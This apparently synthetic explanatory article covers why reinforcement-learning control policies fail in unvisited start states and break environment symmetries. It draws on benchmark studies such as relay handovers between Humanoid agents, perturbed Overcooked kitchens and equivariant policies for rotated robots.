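# Why reinforcement-learning policies fail in unvisited states and break the symmetries of their environments

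## Policies, visited states and the symmetries of an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state of the environment to an action or to probabilities of actions. Much of the research uses simulated robots that learn to walk, run or balance. Such tasks are called continuous control because their states and actions are real numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and torques.

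A policy can control a robot well for a whole episode and still fail when the robot starts in another posture or facing another way, even though the floor, motors and reward are unchanged. Sometimes the new state is a mirror image or rotated copy of one that the policy handles well. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training leaves the policy's behaviour undetermined in states the agent never visits. Another is that agents learn shortcuts that work only while they behave in their usual way. A third is that ordinary neural networks have no symmetry built into them.

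### A walking robot as a decision process

*Ant* is one of Gymnasium's ready-made environments for testing reinforcement learning. The Ant is a four-legged robot, 75 centimetres tall and weighing about 911 grams, with two links in each leg and a motor at each of its eight hinges. Its task is to run in one fixed direction, along the x axis.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. The description has six parts:

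- S, the states. For the Ant these comprise the height and orientation of the torso, the eight joint angles, the velocities of all these, and the contact forces on the body. The torso's x and y coordinates belong to the state too, though the policy does not receive them by default.
- A, the actions: eight torques, each between −1 and 1.
- P(s' | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. Here the simulated laws of mechanics fix it.
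- r(s, a), the reward. The Ant earns 1 point per step for staying at a healthy height, plus its velocity along the x axis in metres per second, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts.
- ρ₀, the initial-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. The Ant starts upright and facing along the x axis, with small random disturbances to its pose and velocities. The disturbances turn it less than 15 degrees from that heading.
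- γ, the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, but ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre. The return is the total reward over the episode. In theoretical work it is usually the discounted total, in which the reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the corresponding values for an optimal policy. The goal of training is a policy with a high average V^π(s₀) over start states s₀ drawn from ρ₀.

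### Which states a policy visits

Once the start distribution and the policy are fixed, so is the frequency with which each state occurs. This is the visitation distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it for pairs of states and actions; for states alone the formula becomes

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s), with s₀ drawn from ρ₀ and actions from π.

The sum runs over all time steps, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a visit at step 100 counts about 37 percent as much as a visit at the start. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the quantity more loosely as the fraction of time the agent spends in a state.

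An Ant that has learned to gallop spends nearly all of its time in upright, forward-facing running postures. A different policy would produce a different distribution of visited states. Unlike ordinary supervised learning, where the dataset exists before learning begins, reinforcement learning uses data determined by the agent's own behaviour, so a robot that never turns round gathers no experience of facing backwards.

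Coverage, meaning how much of the state space the training data contains, matters even when a policy only has to learn to do well from one start state. Agarwal and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments to its parameters. Several of their bounds on training time contain the largest ratio, across all states, between the fraction of time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability that training starts there. If the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in a state where one training episode in a thousand begins, this ratio is at least 100, and the bound for the simplest method grows with the square of the ratio. They also prove that first-order methods cannot entirely avoid this kind of dependence, even with perfect gradients. The natural policy gradient, a more elaborate method, does avoid it in the idealised case of a separate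 parameter for every state and action. With or without this dependence, the guarantee concerns only the return from the chosen start state, so a policy could satisfy it and still behave in any way in states it never reaches from there.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states of an environment by how an agent could come to be in them. On-policy states are those that the agent encounters with probability above a small threshold α when it follows its learned policy from a training start. Off-policy states are those it does not encounter in this way but would under some other policy. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy reaches from the training starts with probability above α. (Confusingly, "off-policy" also describes algorithms that learn from data gathered by other policies. That is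 a separate matter.)

A small grid, simplified from one of theirs, shows the division. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row and has three moves: right, up-and-right, and down-and-right. The goal, at the right end of the same row, gives a reward of 1. The learned policy always moves straight right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
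| Row 1 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
| Row 2 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
| Row 3 | start | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | goal |
| Row 4 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
| Row 5 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |

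Every move takes the agent one column to the right, so it can never reach the left-hand corners. The corners are still valid states, and an agent placed in one can reach the goal.

Testing an agent in states that cannot occur rules out memory as an explanation for good behaviour, and an outside evaluator can know this without seeing any training records. Off-policy states don't offer the same assurance. Witty and colleagues point out that an agent with no ability to generalise, which merely keeps a table of values, could explore every off-policy state during training and then act well in all of them. For the same reason, an off-policy state is not necessarily an unvisited one, meaning a valid state that occurred rarely or never during training. An earlier, less capable version of the policy may have visited it many times.

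The Ant has states of each kind. Facing backwards is off-policy for a robot that has learned to run straight ahead, since a different policy could turn it round. A position 100 kilometres from the origin is unreachable in an episode of 50 simulated seconds, but it would be harmless. Gymnasium leaves the x and y coordinates out of the observation by default, so the policy receives the same numbers there as at the origin. The observation does include the torso's orientation, so a new heading gives the policy numbers it has not received before.

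In all these cases, the transition probabilities P, the reward and the way the agent observes the state are the same as in training, and only the state is unfamiliar. If the physics changes, as with a slippery floor or a heavier torso, P differs, and the old policy may be wrong even in states that were visited often in training. If the appearance changes, as when a floor seen through a camera is repainted, the underlying state may be familiar while the observation of it is new. If the agent has learned the wrong goal, it acts competently but pursues something its designers did not intend.

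### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

Some unfamiliar states are familiar ones in disguise. A symmetry of an environment is a reversible transformation g of states and actions that leaves transitions and rewards unchanged. For all s, a and s',

P(gs' | gs, ga) = P(s' | s, a) and r(gs, ga) = r(s, a).

*SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) calls a decision process with this property group-invariant. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. A mirror reflection and "do nothing" together form the smallest group beyond "do nothing" alone. The rotations of a plane form a larger group, called SO(2).

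A pole balanced on a cart is about the simplest example. *Reflex* (Zhen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its state by the pole's angle, the pole's angular velocity and the cart's velocity. The reflection reverses the signs of all three and of the force on the cart. If a push to the right rescues a pole that leans right, an equal push to the left rescues a pole that leans left by the same amount.

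For the Ant, the mirror runs lengthwise along the body. The left and right legs swap places, as do their torques. The torso's sideways velocity changes sign, while its forward and vertical velocities stay the same. The mirror also reverses rolling and turning, but not forward pitching. Zhen and colleagues worked out such rules for each kind of physical quantity and checked by hand that the Ant's transitions and rewards satisfy the two conditions.

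A function is invariant if transforming its input doesn't change its output: V(gs) = V(s). A policy is equivariant if its action transforms along with the state: π(gs) = gπ(s), or, for a policy that chooses at random, π(ga | gs) = π(a | s). In the grid, the mirror swaps row 1 with row 5 and row 2 with row 4, and it swaps the two diagonal moves. An equivariant policy that goes down-and-right from a cell in row 2 must therefore go up-and-right from the matching cell in row 4.

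The equivariance error, ‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖, measures how far a policy departs from this ideal. It is the distance between the policy's action in the transformed state and the transformed version of its action in the original state. For example, if a policy pushes the cart right with a force of 3 when the pole leans right, but left with a force of only 1 in the mirrored state, the error is 2. Zhen and colleagues average the squared error over the states the agent visits and add it to the training objective as a penalty. Other researchers use equivariant networks, whose architecture forces the error to zero.

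### Why symmetric tasks have symmetric solutions

If an environment has a symmetry, any plan that works from s has a mirrored counterpart that works equally well from gs. Zhen and colleagues turn this intuition, which they trace back to work including Zinkevich and Balch (2001), in *Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications*, into a short proof. The optimal value function V∗ is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation,

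V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V∗(s') ],

where the sum runs over next states s'. Now define a second function W by W(s) = V∗(gs), and put W in place of V∗ on the right-hand side. The symmetry conditions allow r(gs, ga) to replace r(s, a), and P(gs' | gs, ga) to replace P(s' | s, a). The expression becomes

max over a of [ r(gs, ga) + γ Σ P(gs' | gs, ga) V∗(gs') ].

Because g is reversible, ga runs through all the actions as a does, and gs' runs through all the states as s' does. So this expression is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at the state gs, which equals V∗(gs) = W(s). W therefore satisfies the same equation as V∗. The equation has only one solution, so W = V∗, and V∗(gs) = V∗(s) for every state s.

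The same substitution gives Q∗(gs, ga) = Q∗(s, a), so an action a is among the best in s exactly when ga is among the best in gs. If each state has finitely many best actions, a policy that picks uniformly at random among them is both optimal and equivariant.

The random choice matters more than some statements of the result suggest. Wang and colleagues write that the optimal policy is equivariant, although there can be more than one. Zhen and colleagues offer a version for deterministic policies, which break ties by taking the first of the best actions in a fixed ordering, and they assume that the symmetry preserves this ordering. A reflection that swaps two actions reverses their order, so it violates this assumption. In the grid, the agent's start cell is its own mirror image. If a wall stands directly in front of it, the two diagonal moves are tied for best, and an optimal policy respects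 the symmetry only if it chooses each with equal probability. For the Ant, the need for a random choice arises only in poses and motions that are exactly their own mirror images. Elsewhere, a deterministic policy can break a tie in one state and take the mirrored action in the mirrored state.

Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* that, for episodes of fixed length, every equivariant policy has an invariant value function, even if the policy is not optimal. A poor but equivariant policy is therefore equally poor in a state and in its mirror image. If a policy's expected return differs between the two, the policy is not equivariant.

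None of these arguments depends on the start distribution, but it affects which states the agent visits. *Beyond Topology* (2025), a paper on legged robots, assumes that the start distribution, transitions and rewards are symmetric. When all three are symmetric and the policy is equivariant, a state and its mirror image occur equally often. The Ant's random disturbances favour neither left nor right, but they strongly favour one heading, so rotated states are much rarer in its training than mirrored states have to be.

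### Symmetric physics, asymmetric tasks

Rotating the Ant satisfies the definition's condition on P but not its condition on r. On a flat, uniform floor, the laws of mechanics do not depend on compass direction, so if we turn the robot by 90 degrees about the vertical and apply the same torques, it runs just as before, but along the y axis. The reward, however, is for velocity along x. A robot that received 2 points per step for running at 2 metres per second now receives nothing for its speed. Running along the x axis is therefore not a rotation-symmetric task, and its optimal policy should get the turned robot moving along x again rather than simply rotate its actions with the robot.

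Wang and colleagues make this distinction for robot arms. The physics of grasping is symmetric under rotation of the reference frame, but the reward must also be designed to be symmetric. This requirement is often easy to meet for walking robots. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) studies two commercial four-legged robots whose transitions are symmetric because their left and right limbs match and their torso mass is evenly distributed. Their rewards are commonly symmetric too, because they depend on relative distances, tracking errors and events such as falls.

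The task is rotationally symmetric again once the target direction is part of the state and rotates with everything else. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for goals in general. It combines a state s and a goal z into one enlarged state (s, z), which g maps to (gs, gz). An Ant that faces north and must run north is then a rotated copy of one that faces east and must run east, but not of one that faces north and must run east. Experiments that rotate a robot but not its target put it in an unvisited state, but they do not test whether its policy respects a symmetry of the task.

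### When asymmetry is harmless

An asymmetric policy can also be optimal. In the grid without the wall, every path to the goal takes five moves, so the agent can go up-and-right first and come back down later without adding any moves. A policy that always does this collects the full reward, but it has an equivariance error at the start cell, where the mirrored action would be down-and-right. The proof shows only that some optimal policy is equivariant, so a learning algorithm may find an optimal policy that is not.

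Robotics papers tend to put this more strongly. *Morphological Symmetries in Robotics* (2024) concludes that the optimal policy for a symmetric two-legged robot is ambidextrous, though only "under mild assumptions". Such assumptions matter when two behaviours are equally good. If the robot is equally fast leading with either leg, it loses nothing by always leading with the left. In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*, Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) distinguish symmetry in the motion from symmetry in how well the robot does its task. They describe a four-legged robot that may walk forwards with one gait and backwards with another, even though its body is symmetrical about the torso. They count this as a defect of training, but a difference in gait does not by itself show that the robot does worse in one direction.

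Returns can settle the question where actions cannot. Suppose that the task really is symmetric and that a policy earns less from gs than from s. Then

V^π(gs) < V^π(s) ≤ V∗(s) = V∗(gs).

The policy's return at gs is below the optimum by at least the difference between its returns at s and gs. We can calculate this bound without knowing the optimal policy. For example, if a robot earns 5,000 points from one pose and 1,200 from its mirror image, it falls at least 3,800 points short of the optimum in the second pose. Equal returns are weaker evidence about the policy's quality, because it can perform equally badly in both states.

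## What control benchmarks show about unvisited states

A benchmark score for a walking robot is the average return over episodes that begin in the benchmark's start states. In the standard tasks those start states are almost identical, so a policy can score extremely well without reaching most of the poses its robot could take. A separate experiment is needed to find out what the policy does in those poses.

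### Narrow starts and early endings

In 2017, researchers tested new continuous-control algorithms mainly on OpenAI Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium. In its walking tasks, including Ant, each episode starts from nearly the same pose and ends early if the robot falls. These rules steer learning towards walking, as intended, but they also keep the robot from gathering any experience of lying on the floor, so it can't learn to get up.

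In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) examined what policies learn under such rules. They trained six simulated robots, from a swimmer to a humanoid, with much simpler policies than the neural networks then in common use. In their linear policies, each motor torque is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant and some random noise. A slightly richer type applies a fixed set of random sine functions to the observations before taking the weighted sum.

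These simple rules did about as well as the networks. With the noise switched off, the linear policies came within 14 percent of published neural-network scores on five of the robots and scored almost three times as high on the swimmer. On the humanoid, the most complicated robot, the linear policy scored 6,440 and the network 6,482. The sine-based policies beat the networks on every robot except the Ant.

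Policies that scored highly were not generally competent. The walker, a two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane, walked very well if it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up again. The swimmer could not turn after the researchers changed its heading. The target direction stayed the same, so this was not a test of symmetry. Rajeswaran and colleagues call such policies "trajectory centric" because they work well only in the narrow range of states that the robot tended to visit during training.

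Linear and sine-based policies were brittle too, although they have far fewer adjustable numbers than modern neural networks, which have enough to memorise a great deal. The cause of the failures therefore can't be peculiar to deep networks.

### Changing where training begins

The same researchers then redesigned the tasks. In some episodes the walker began face down on the floor, and the swimmer and the Ant began facing in random directions. Falling no longer ended an episode.

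To see which change mattered, they compared three ways of training the walker and the one-legged hopper. The first kept the rule that ends an episode after a fall. The second dropped that rule but kept the narrow start states. The third dropped the rule and used diverse start states. The swimmer's task never had such a rule, so they compared only narrow and diverse starts for it. They then tested the robots with disturbances that none had met in training. They pushed the walker and hopper along their direction of travel for half a second, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees to either side, and measured how far each robot got. The robots trained from diverse starts went farthest.

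Turning the swimmer changes only its state, but pushing the robot also changes the transition probabilities for the half second that the outside force acts. The robot is in an unusual posture under ordinary physics only after the push ends.

The redesigned tasks also had new rewards, which penalised the swimmer for facing the wrong way and the walker for having its torso at the wrong height, and the researchers changed some masses and motor strengths. They do not state whether all the training set-ups shared these changes, which weakens the comparison further. If only the robots with diverse starts received the new rewards, some of their advantage may have come from being rewarded directly for turning round or standing up.

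The type of policy also mattered more when the policy had to recover from many different states. On the redesigned walker, a policy with 500 sine functions scored highest, followed by a neural network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. This suggests that linear policies could match neural networks on the original tasks partly because those tasks were so simple.

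### Taking over from a stranger

When a policy fails in a new state, the policy may not be at fault, because no policy can recover from some states. A humanoid that is already halfway to the floor, for example, will hit it under any policy. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) avoids this problem by letting one trained agent control the robot for a while, then handing control mid-run to another agent that was trained separately. Since the first agent was on its way to a high return, the state at the handover must have been manageable.

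The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. All had good average returns in ordinary testing. Each agent took a turn as the stranger and produced 200 runs. The researchers kept the better half of these and drew five states from each run, giving 500 states from which the other agents took over. A handover failed if the simulator ended the episode within the next 500 steps, which usually means the robot fell.

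The table shows the percentage of failed handovers between agents trained with the same algorithm that differed only in their random seeds. The figures in brackets are the failure percentages when the first agent carried on instead. SAC, TD3 and PPO are widely used algorithms. PPO limits how far the policy can change in each update, while SAC gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

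| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.9) | 60.5 (0.6) | 81.6 (3.9) |
| Walker2d, two legs | 26.9 (0.8) | 36.9 (0.3) | 70.1 (0.0) |
| Hopper, one leg | 32.6 (0.4) | 19.8 (0.5) | 56.5 (0.9) |
| Ant, four legs | 2.7 (0.6) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) |

The paper's abstract describes the 3.9 percent for PPO on the Humanoid as the failure rate in "regular testing", but the results section defines it as the rate at which the strangers failed when they continued from their own states. The second definition makes the figure a better baseline, because it shows that a competent policy can nearly always survive from these same states. For SAC the two measures hardly differ, and its failure rate from the Humanoid's normal start states was 0.6 percent.

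The results vary widely around these averages. For SAC on the Humanoid, the average is 38 percent, with a reported spread of 34 percentage points either side. The results also depend on which stranger the agent takes over from. TD3 agents failed in 96.2 percent of the states left by Humanoid agents trained with SA-PPO, a variant of PPO designed to withstand disturbed sensor readings.

Lan and colleagues saw how the falls happened by watching the simulations. Each SAC agent balances the Humanoid by holding its upper body in a different fixed posture. The agent that takes over has to move the body from the previous agent's posture to its own without losing balance, which it never has to do when it runs alone. A two-dimensional map of the states of six Humanoid agents showed six almost separate clouds, even for agents that had learned with the same algorithm. Such maps distort distances, so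 the gaps between the clouds are suggestive rather than exact.

Training against disturbed sensor readings was a poor substitute for experience of other postures. On the Humanoid, SA-PPO agents failed in 63.2 percent of the states where ordinary PPO agents left off, compared with 81.6 percent for PPO agents. But on Walker2d, agents trained with a related method, ATLA-PPO, did slightly worse than PPO agents, failing in 75.1 percent of such states compared with 70.1 percent.

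### Starting from other agents' states, and from old ones

The relay experiments also test diverse start states more cleanly than the redesigned Gym tasks. Lan and colleagues first trained helper agents with SAC. They then trained a new SAC agent in the usual way, except that about nine out of ten episodes began in a state taken from a helper's run. The physics and the reward stayed the same.

Adding start states from a single helper raised the Humanoid's failure rate in states left by unfamiliar SAC agents from 38.0 to 55.7 percent, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that helper's runs. The rate was 41.5 percent with two helpers, 24.0 with four and 11.4 with eight. Sixteen helpers brought no further improvement on this robot. The benefit extended to styles of movement that no helper had shown. Although all the helpers had learned with SAC, using sixteen of them reduced the failure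 rate in states left by PPO agents from 48.8 to 25.0 percent. In states left by SA-PPO agents, the rate was still 58.1 percent.

Because training helpers takes a lot of resources, the researchers also tried Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which lets an agent restart from states that led to good rewards earlier in its own training. Before each restart, the agent compares five of these stored states and picks the one with the lowest estimated value under its current policy, presumably the one it now handles worst. The Humanoid's failure rate fell to 5.8 percent in states reached by SAC agents and 25.2 percent in states reached by SA-PPO agents. When the stored states were chosen at random, the rates were higher, at 19.7 and 64.2 percent.

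These agents performed no worse in ordinary testing. After the same three million training steps, their average return on the Humanoid was 5,899, compared with 5,650 for standard SAC. So the original failures were not an inevitable result of the learning algorithm or the amount of training. Many of the useful start states came from the agent's own history, so some failures may occur in off-policy states that the agent had already visited.

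An agent's value estimates give partial warning of failure. A SAC agent on the Humanoid assigned an average value of 590 to its own states. For other agents' states, the average was 305 where it went on to run successfully and 103 where it fell. In the states where it ran successfully, it earned as much over the next 500 steps as the other agents did, so many of its estimates there were too low. The estimates for successful runs and falls overlap considerably, so a low value does not reliably predict a fall.

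### Why some failures are mild

The Ant hardly ever failed the relay test. Its four legs make it hard to knock over, and the test counts only episodes that end early as failures. An Ant that stayed on its feet but ran slowly or in the wrong direction would pass. Its low failure rates therefore show that it can survive in states reached by another agent, but not that it can do its task there.

An earlier experiment found similarly small drops in performance on a robot that doesn't need to balance. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. A random seed determined the start state and the position of the box. They trained on between 1 and 100 seeds, tested on 100 new ones, and then widened the range of start states by multiplying each one by a factor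 of up to 100.

Scores in this task are negative, and values nearer zero are better. After training on 100 seeds, the arm scored −49.7 from normal start states, −50.3 when the range of start states was 20 times as wide, and −58.9 when it was 100 times as wide. From normal start states, an arm trained on one seed scored −101.1, and an arm trained on five scored −52.8. The variety of training episodes therefore affected the score much more than the widening of the test range did. Part of this effect comes from new goals rather than new states, because each seed also moved the box. And if the original range was very narrow, a range 20 times as wide may still have contained few unfamiliar states.

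Together with the relay results, this suggests that how much an unfamiliar state hurts performance depends on what happens after a bad action. A throwing arm that begins with a clumsy movement loses some points, but a humanoid that does the same may be on the floor a second later, in a state it never learned to recover from.

### Noise and altered bodies in current benchmarks

PPO and SAC are still standard points of comparison. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025) and *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang et al., 2026) both test them on far more tasks than the early studies used. But both benchmarks concentrate on disturbances to sensors, actions and bodies, and provide less evidence about what happens when the robot starts somewhere new.

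Disturbed sensors are easy to confuse with new states. Gu and colleagues describe attacks on the "state", but they alter the agent's observation of it. Suppose an upright robot's sensors wrongly report a lean of 10 degrees. The robot should carry on as before, but if it really is leaning by 10 degrees, it should correct the lean. The policy receives the same numbers in both cases, so a policy that has learned to disregard small deviations will do better when the sensors are wrong and worse when the robot is leaning. This may be one reason why agents trained against sensor noise gained so little in the relay test.

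*Robust Gymnasium* is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot controlled by PPO or SAC. Performance declined quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the agents had trained without noise. In another experiment, a large language model chose false observations for a PPO agent controlling the Ant. These lowered performance more than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps lowered it more than attacks every 500.

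Other experiments changed the physics by varying gravity and wind for the Ant and the length of the torso and feet for the Hopper. OMPO, an algorithm meant to cope with such shifts, performed far worse than under constant conditions. Two tasks for a robot arm come closest to testing new states. In one, the distance to a door varies together with the height of its handle, and in the other, an object's position varies together with its colour. Of three algorithms designed for robustness, RSC, ATLA and DBC, RSC performed best on these tasks. Of all these changes, only a new position can count as a new state, and only if the object could have been there in the original environment. The experiments do not show how a policy acts in states it has never visited, because these variations were present during training as well as testing.

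A noisy sensor or motor can also lead to unvisited states indirectly. One wrong action can tip the robot into an unusual posture, and the policy must then handle both the noise and the posture. The drop in score does not measure their effects separately.

*MSK-Bench* has the same difficulty, though its numbers are more detailed. It simulates a human body with 416 muscles in 22 tasks, including standing, running, climbing stairs and opening a door. Ou and colleagues compare PPO and SAC with two algorithms for bodies with many muscles: DepRL, which explores through coordinated movements rather than independent random twitches, and DynSyn-SAC, which groups muscles that work together. The researchers add noise to the actions, add noise to the observations, or change the physics by multiplying the strength of each muscle by a random factor.

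In the training environment, the average success rates across all tasks are 52.0 percent for DynSyn-SAC, 48.4 for DepRL, 12.8 for SAC and 3.4 for PPO. PPO succeeds only at chin-ups, so its results can't show much about robustness. The researchers summarise the effect of each disturbance by averaging the success rate over a range of strengths, starting from zero. For DynSyn-SAC this average is 46.7 percent with noisy actions, 43.4 with noisy observations and 34.8 with altered muscles. In the same order, the figures are 53.1, 38.1 and 39.8 for DepRL, and 15.4, 4.3 and 14.5 for SAC.

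Individual tasks show larger and less regular drops. The table gives success rates in percent, with each disturbance at its greatest strength.

| Task and algorithm | Undisturbed | Noisy actions | Noisy observations | Muscle strength changed by up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, SAC | 100 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
| Running, DynSyn-SAC | 96 | 68 | 80 | 0 |
| Moving over sliding terrain, DepRL | 100 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
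| Crawling, DynSyn-SAC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The declines can be abrupt. The running policy succeeds in 88 percent of episodes when muscle strengths vary by up to 5 percent, but in only 2 percent when they vary by up to 10 percent. The standing policy fails completely at the smallest level of observation noise, but changes in muscle strength don't affect it. If resistance to one disturbance predicts resistance to another this poorly, none of these tests can replace a test from new start states.

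*MSK-Bench* has no such test, and its tasks keep much of the structure that Rajeswaran and colleagues criticised in 2017. The standing task begins with the body at rest in a neutral pose and ends if its centre of mass sinks below 0.8 metres. The running task begins from an ordinary standing position and ends if the pelvis drops below 0.45 metres or the body falls backwards. The walking task has a somewhat broader range of start states, drawn from different moments of an artificial walk. But the published scores don't measure how a policy that can run from a standing start would behave if it began on its knees.

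### New states in an unchanged kitchen

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, change only the start state. Their experiments use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, dish up the soup and deliver it. They chose this grid game over a continuous-control task because the standard robot simulations have few objects to rearrange.

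The game normally begins with every counter empty. Before play starts, an adversary may make up to three small changes, each placing an onion or a dish on a counter or onions in an empty pot. All the resulting states could arise in normal play, and the rules, rewards and observations are unchanged. To choose the changes, Wang and Liu use recordings of the agent's usual games to estimate how much each possible change would lower the probability of the action the agent normally takes. They discard changes that already occur often in those games, so the remaining changes are rare or new to the agent.

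They tested agents in six kitchen layouts. Some agents had learned by self-play, with one policy controlling both cooks, and others by fictitious co-play, in which the agent practises with a varied set of partners. Both kinds learned with PPO. These are the average scores over the six layouts:

| Training | Normal start | Random changes | Adversary's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
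| Fictitious co-play, with extra training | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL, which trains against sensor noise | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Diverse start states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Most of the loss occurs without an adversary. Placing a few objects at random lowers the self-play agents' score by almost 90 percent, or roughly 330 points. The added difficulty of the altered kitchens is too small to explain this loss, since agents with better training score 249 in them. Another policy can therefore earn at least 200 of the lost points.

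The agents in the first two rows had trained for ten million steps, then for eight million more from the normal start state. They remained fragile, so more experience of the same kind did not fix the problem. RADIAL, a method for resisting small errors in observations, lowered the normal score by a third and gave only modest protection, much as noise-resistant training had done for the walking robots. Training from diverse start states helped far more and barely lowered the score in the normal kitchen.

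However, an agent that is helpless in an altered kitchen cannot learn from starting there, because it earns no reward for reinforcement learning to build on. The walking experiments did not show this limitation of diverse start states. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore first uses supervised learning to teach the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it already acts in the normal one. The agent then practises from a mixture of normal and altered start states. Agents trained this way scored about 30 percent more after random changes than agents trained from the same mixture without the supervised stage.

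## What control benchmarks show about rotated and mirrored states

An agent in a rearranged kitchen needs a new plan, but a robot that starts facing north instead of east can reuse the same motor commands if its target has rotated with it. Whether the policy issues those commands depends first on the observations it receives.

### What the observations leave out

A policy acts on an observation o(s) computed from the state. If a transformation g leaves the observation unchanged, so that o(gs) = o(s), the policy behaves the same way in s and gs, regardless of its network or training. This is the correct behaviour when g shifts or turns a whole robot on a flat floor. A joint torque acts between two parts of the body, so the same torque value produces the same push wherever the robot stands and whichever way it faces. The transformed action ga is therefore just a, and the condition for equivariance,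 π(gs) = gπ(s), reduces to π(gs) = π(s). A designer can satisfy this condition by leaving out of the observation the few numbers that these movements change.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists eleven tasks that run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. EnvPool implements the same tasks separately, and its documentation, *Mujoco (gym)*, describes what each observation contains.

| Task | Horizontal position | Heading |
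|---|---|---|
| Ant, Humanoid, Humanoid Standup, Swimmer | left out | included |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | left out | none, because the robot moves in a vertical plane |
| Inverted Pendulum, Inverted Double Pendulum | included, as the position of the cart | none, because the cart moves along a line |
| Reacher, Pusher (arms on a fixed base) | included, as the position of the target | included, through joint angles and coordinates |

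In seven of the eleven tasks, the policy receives the same numbers wherever the robot is. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page presents leaving out the robot's position as a way to induce "position-agnostic behavior". A policy without memory has no other way to find out where the robot is, so the omission guarantees this behavior.

Policies for the Ant, the humanoid and the swimmer receive the body's absolute orientation and its velocity along the fixed x and y axes. Hiding the orientation alone would not make a policy behave the same way at every heading, because running north and running east would still produce different velocity readings. The start states also cover few headings. Under the noise settings in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* and *Swimmer* pages, the humanoid starts within 2 degrees of its usual heading and the swimmer within 6.

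Including the heading makes sense because all three robots earn their reward for speed along the x axis, and a policy that could not sense its direction could not correct a drift away from that axis. Because the reward depends on direction, these tasks were never symmetric under rotation. The swimmer's trouble in the 2017 heading test was therefore a failure in an unvisited state rather than a broken symmetry.

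Two tasks in the list are exceptions. In Humanoid Standup, the robot only has to get up from the floor, so the compass direction it faces doesn't affect the reward. The observation described on the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page omits the torso's x and y coordinates but includes its orientation. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to touch a target. Rotating the arm and target together about the base changes neither the physics nor the distance between them, but it does change the sines and cosines of the arm's angles and the target's coordinates, which the Farama Foundation includes in the observation. A policy that did worse at some angles in either task would be breaking a true symmetry.

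Planar robots can't change heading, but they can tilt. Walker2d's observations rightly include the torso angle, because gravity affects an upright walker differently from a toppling one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the episode ends if the torso tilts more than 1 radian.

### Turning the robot and its target together

A fair test of rotation needs a task in which the target can turn with the robot. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subequivariant Graph Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments*, built such tasks from planar robots. They gave each joint three motors instead of one so that the robots could turn. Each episode starts with the robot facing a random direction, and its destination is up to 10 kilometres away. The policy receives the direction of the destination. The reward includes speed towards the destination and, for every robot except the hopper,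 speed in the direction the torso faces. Turning the robot and its destination by the same angle about the vertical changes neither the physics nor the reward, so this rotation is a symmetry of the task.

The experiment compared two transformers, the kind of network that underlies large language models. Both had the same inputs and the same learning algorithm, TD3. The first, SWAT, handles each limb as a separate item, so it can control bodies of different shapes. The architecture of the second, SET, forces it to be equivariant under rotation about the vertical axis.

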